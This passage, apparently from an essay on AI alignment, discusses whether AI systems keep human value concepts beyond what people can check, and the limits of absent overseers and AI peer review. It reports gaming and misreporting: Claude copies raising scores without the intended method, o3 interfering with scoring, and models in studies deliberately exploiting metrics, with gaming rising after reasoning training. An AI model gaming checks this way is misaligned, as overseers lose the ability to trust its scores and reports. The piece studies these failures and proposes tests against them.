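The Claude copies improved their methods by submitting predictions, as often as they liked, to a server that held the right answers and reported a score. Some of them found ways to raise the score without using the supervisor. One noticed, for instance, that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. Past the detection limit there is no such server, because nobody has the right answers. Developers would have to find a method on concepts they can check and then trust it on one they can't, and the failures in programming and on Claude Sonnet 4 show that this trust can be misplaced.

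Canavan and colleagues also tested training on easy questions. They trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity, using only statements about which of two numbers is larger. Given one safe and one malicious sequence of computer commands, the classifier ranked them correctly 87% of the time in a large model and 67% in a smaller one. This is encouraging because a notion of truth learned from arithmetic carried over to a very different task, and did so better in the more capable model. However, of the methods they tried that didn't use correct labels for the hard cases, none was much less confident about political opinions than about mathematics, so an overseer couldn't use that confidence to find the cases where her concept no longer applied.

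A fairer test for value concepts would use cases that experts can judge but novices can't. Researchers could train a medical AI on first-year students' verdicts about harm, then compare its verdicts on harder cases with those of senior doctors. If more capable models kept agreeing with the doctors, that would be evidence that the concept carries over. A model that made the students' mistakes would have learned to predict the students' verdicts rather than identify harm. Even a good result would cover only cases that some human can judge.

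### Knowing what people mean

People are often better at applying a concept than at explaining it. A nurse may know that a frightened patient hasn't really consented, and still define consent in a way that includes this patient's case. An AI that has read thousands of such judgments might predict the nurse's next one better than her own definition would. If so, developers wouldn't need to define the concept or teach it from scratch.

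In his post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett argues that some earlier researchers expected it to be very hard to specify human values in a form a machine could use, and that GPT-4's fairly good grasp of human directions and moral limits made this look much easier. He doesn't claim they thought AI would fail to understand human values. One reply was that knowing when to call 911 was never the hard part. That is fair, since any reasonable version of a concept gives the same answer in easy cases, but Barnett's point still removes one obstacle.

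Fluent definitions are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but all seven often failed to apply a concept they had just defined when sorting, producing or editing examples. Those models are old now, and newer ones probably do better.

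The more serious objection is that a system can know a concept perfectly without acting on it. A reply to Wentworth's post on natural abstraction compares an AI to an actor who can play Abraham Lincoln convincingly on a film set and behave differently when he gets home. We can tell from a good performance that he knows how Lincoln would behave, but not what he will do when the filming stops.

An AI can recognise what a user intends and still sometimes act against it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes tests in which OpenAI's o3 sometimes got high scores by interfering with the scoring instead of doing the task. After one such plan, METR asked o3 whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks it reliably said it had done what the user wanted, so it did not recognise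 the conflict in every case. When METR presented a task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. METR knew of only one comparable case among the people who had tried its tasks, although they earned more for higher scores.

This behaviour was rare on most tasks. METR found it in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set. But later work suggests that a common kind of training encourages it. For *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight situations in which a model could score well by doing something nobody wanted. In one, a customer service agent had to send every customer a link for rating its work, and could raise its average by deliberately leaving out the link after talking to an angry customer. Every leading model they tested took such opportunities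 at least sometimes in most of the situations.

They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards a model for answers that a program can verify. The rate of gaming rose by 32% to 170%. The trained models also mentioned more often that they could get a high score without doing the task properly. Telling a model not to exploit the situation reduced the gaming but didn't end it. So reward can push behaviour away from what people want while the system's knowledge of what they want stays the same or improves. Rates differed a lot between companies' models, which suggests that developers have some control over how much their models game tasks.

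Other gaps between knowing and doing need a different explanation. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a small model that moved around a grid. In three cases it correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose that direction anyway. It gained nothing by walking into a wall, so it probably failed to connect what it knew with what it did. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard values questionnaire and then asked them to choose between actions in 3,000 everyday dilemmas. The values in the models' answers and choices correlated at only about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation for people was about 0.4, so a weak match isn't unique to AI, and some of the mismatch may come from the questionnaire.

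People disagree about how dangerous such a gap would be. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the worry that training gives an AI a mix of strange drives that happen to produce good behaviour in training but lead to catastrophe in unfamiliar situations. He takes this worry seriously but finds it less worrying than Yudkowsky does, especially for systems of intermediate ability, which are also the systems Carlsmith would most like to use for safety research.

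Researchers would learn more about whether a model's concept of harm guides its choices by changing the concept than by asking about it, because a model could answer well without using the concept when it acts. Suppose they found the part of the model that represents harm and altered it so that humiliation no longer counted. If the model then stopped protecting patients from humiliation, its choices must have depended on that representation. If only its definitions changed, its choices depended on something else. Researchers would also need to test cases in which the harmful option earns a higher score, since a concept that guides behaviour only when following it doesn't lower the score would do little to constrain the model.

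### An overseer who isn't there

A system could try to use its knowledge as a guide by asking itself, before it acts, whether its overseers would accept the action. A decorator does much the same when he chooses a colour for a client. If he has the wrong idea of her taste, she can correct him when he phones her, but if he can't reach her, he will choose the colour based on that mistake.

In the replies to Wentworth's post, one commenter argued that this difference is crucial for an AI with an alien ontology. Suppose a system models everything as quantum fields, and its developers train it to match a philosopher's verdicts. While the philosopher is present, his verdicts settle what counts as a match. The system can predict them in its own terms, and any error will show. Once he is gone, or the case is too complex for him, "would he accept this?" has to refer to something inside the system's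 model. That might be his beliefs, but it might also be the sound waves in the part of the room where he used to sit, or the memory of a computer that held his writings. All three gave the right answers in training, but only his beliefs are still a meaningful guide after he leaves.

Another commenter objected that developers routinely test models on examples kept out of training, and usually nobody thinks it matters whether the person who labelled those examples is still present. A system that learned from human writing would also have had a lot of practice at extracting people's opinions from whatever it uses to model them. On this view, the argument shows only that the system might fail to generalise, which everybody already knew. The first commenter replied that this was roughly right, but that after deployment there is no label to reveal the failure, and that experimenters can't study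 what a system does in their absence.

The sceptic seems right about the sound waves. That version fails when the philosopher moves to another room, so varied training would eliminate it quickly. But varied training won't separate versions of the philosopher that a sensible system might confuse, such as what he would say in a hurry, what he would say after a skilful presentation, and what he would say if he understood everything the system knows. The last is the one that matters past the detection limit, and no training label has ever come from a philosopher who understood that much.

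This also limits what a present overseer can do. The diamond's owner is there to give verdicts, but she judges only the camera image. Her verdicts hold the system to what she says, not to what she would say if she knew about the theft, and no overseer who knows about it is there to settle the case.

One suggestion in the same discussion was that somebody could always be present. This would be far too slow for a chatbot with many millions of users, but people could review a random sample. The system would record its prediction of the overseer's verdict before she gave it. If it misjudged 2% of cases, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 errors. The direction of the errors would matter as much as their number. Errors in both directions would suggest that the system had an imperfect but unbiased picture of the overseer. If it had predicted a "yes" and got a "no" in nearly all of them, its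 imagined overseer would have become more permissive than the real one. For harder cases, researchers could wait until people had learned more and see whether their revised verdicts moved towards the system's predictions or away from them.

### AI systems as near-peers

Even if no human overseer is close to an AI in capability, other AI systems may be. They could examine one another's verdicts on a new drug, for example, question the reasoning behind them and object, much as friends might object when a woman who has given up fish eats prawns. This works only if the systems don't all make the same mistakes.

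Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different designs and came from different companies. If that trend continues, AI systems will become less useful as checks on one another as people come to need those checks more.

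Suppose one model is used to correct another, and each gets 20 of 100 questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 4 questions and will give the same wrong answer on only 1 or 2. The second model's answers will therefore differ from the first's on nearly all of the first one's mistakes. If instead both are wrong on 12 questions and choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the second model will repeat about 7 of the first one's 20 mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures this overlap by dividing the number of questions on which both models give the same wrong answer by the number on which at least one is wrong. The result would be about 4% for the first pair and 26% for the second.

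Sometimes a whole group of models gets the same questions wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 37 models and more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. All 37 got the same 160 questions wrong, each with ten possible answers. On one of those questions they all chose the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 of them did. The official answers to a few of these questions may be mistaken. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, and people would choose those too. Even so, an overseer who took agreement among the models as strong evidence would have been misled on these questions.

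Kim and colleagues also found that models grading other models gave too much credit to less accurate ones, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. They gave too little credit to more accurate ones, because a grader can't recognise the right answer to a question it gets wrong itself. AI systems that had all lost part of a concept could likewise underrate a newcomer that still had it. For example, if none of them counted humiliation as a harm, they would mark a newcomer that did as mistaken.

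Models' value judgements look even more uniform than their factual ones. Huang and colleagues used everyday dilemmas to measure how often ten models, five American and five Chinese, favoured each of ten values. The correlation between any two models was at least 0.99, while for pairs of people it ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. These figures describe overall profiles, so two models could match closely and still differ about a particular dilemma. The models' average profile was also very close to the human average, which is reassuring about their current values. But people catch one another's odd uses of a concept partly because they differ, so models this similar may be worse at catching each other's.

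Agreement between systems could also be a good sign. If the natural abstraction hypothesis holds for a concept, well-trained systems will agree about it because they have all learned the same concept that people did. An overseer who sees only the agreement can't tell whether the systems have learned that concept or share a mistake.

Even a varied group of AI systems would need something to keep its concepts tied to their human meanings. Suppose the people of a remote village correct every child who uses a word oddly. The villagers will go on understanding each other, but in three hundred years a visitor from the capital may not understand them. Correction within a group keeps its members' usage close to one another's, but not to that of outsiders. This is usually enough for people, because "fish" means whatever English speakers use it to mean. But a group of AI systems would also have to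 match what people outside the group mean by "harm".

Developers could reward the systems for predicting human verdicts, but those verdicts exist only for cases that people can judge. They could also keep an older model whose concept people were able to test thoroughly, and use it to question its successors. Its concept wouldn't drift without further training, but it would fall behind in ability and eventually have as much trouble following its successors as people do. Developers would then have to rely again on training that carries over to new cases, or on the systems' knowledge of what people mean. Peer systems could still help a great deal when only one system goes wrong, since the others would probably notice.

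Researchers could test how well a group of models keeps a concept in place by deliberately changing the concept in some of them. They could train one of ten models to leave humiliation out of "harm", then have the group discuss difficult cases and see whether any member reports a problem to a human. They could then repeat the test with three altered models, then six, then nine. If a single unaltered model reliably reported the problem and didn't back down when the rest disagreed, developers would have a good reason to keep at least one very different system in every group. If the reports stopped once the altered models were in the majority, the group would be enforcing its own meaning of the word.
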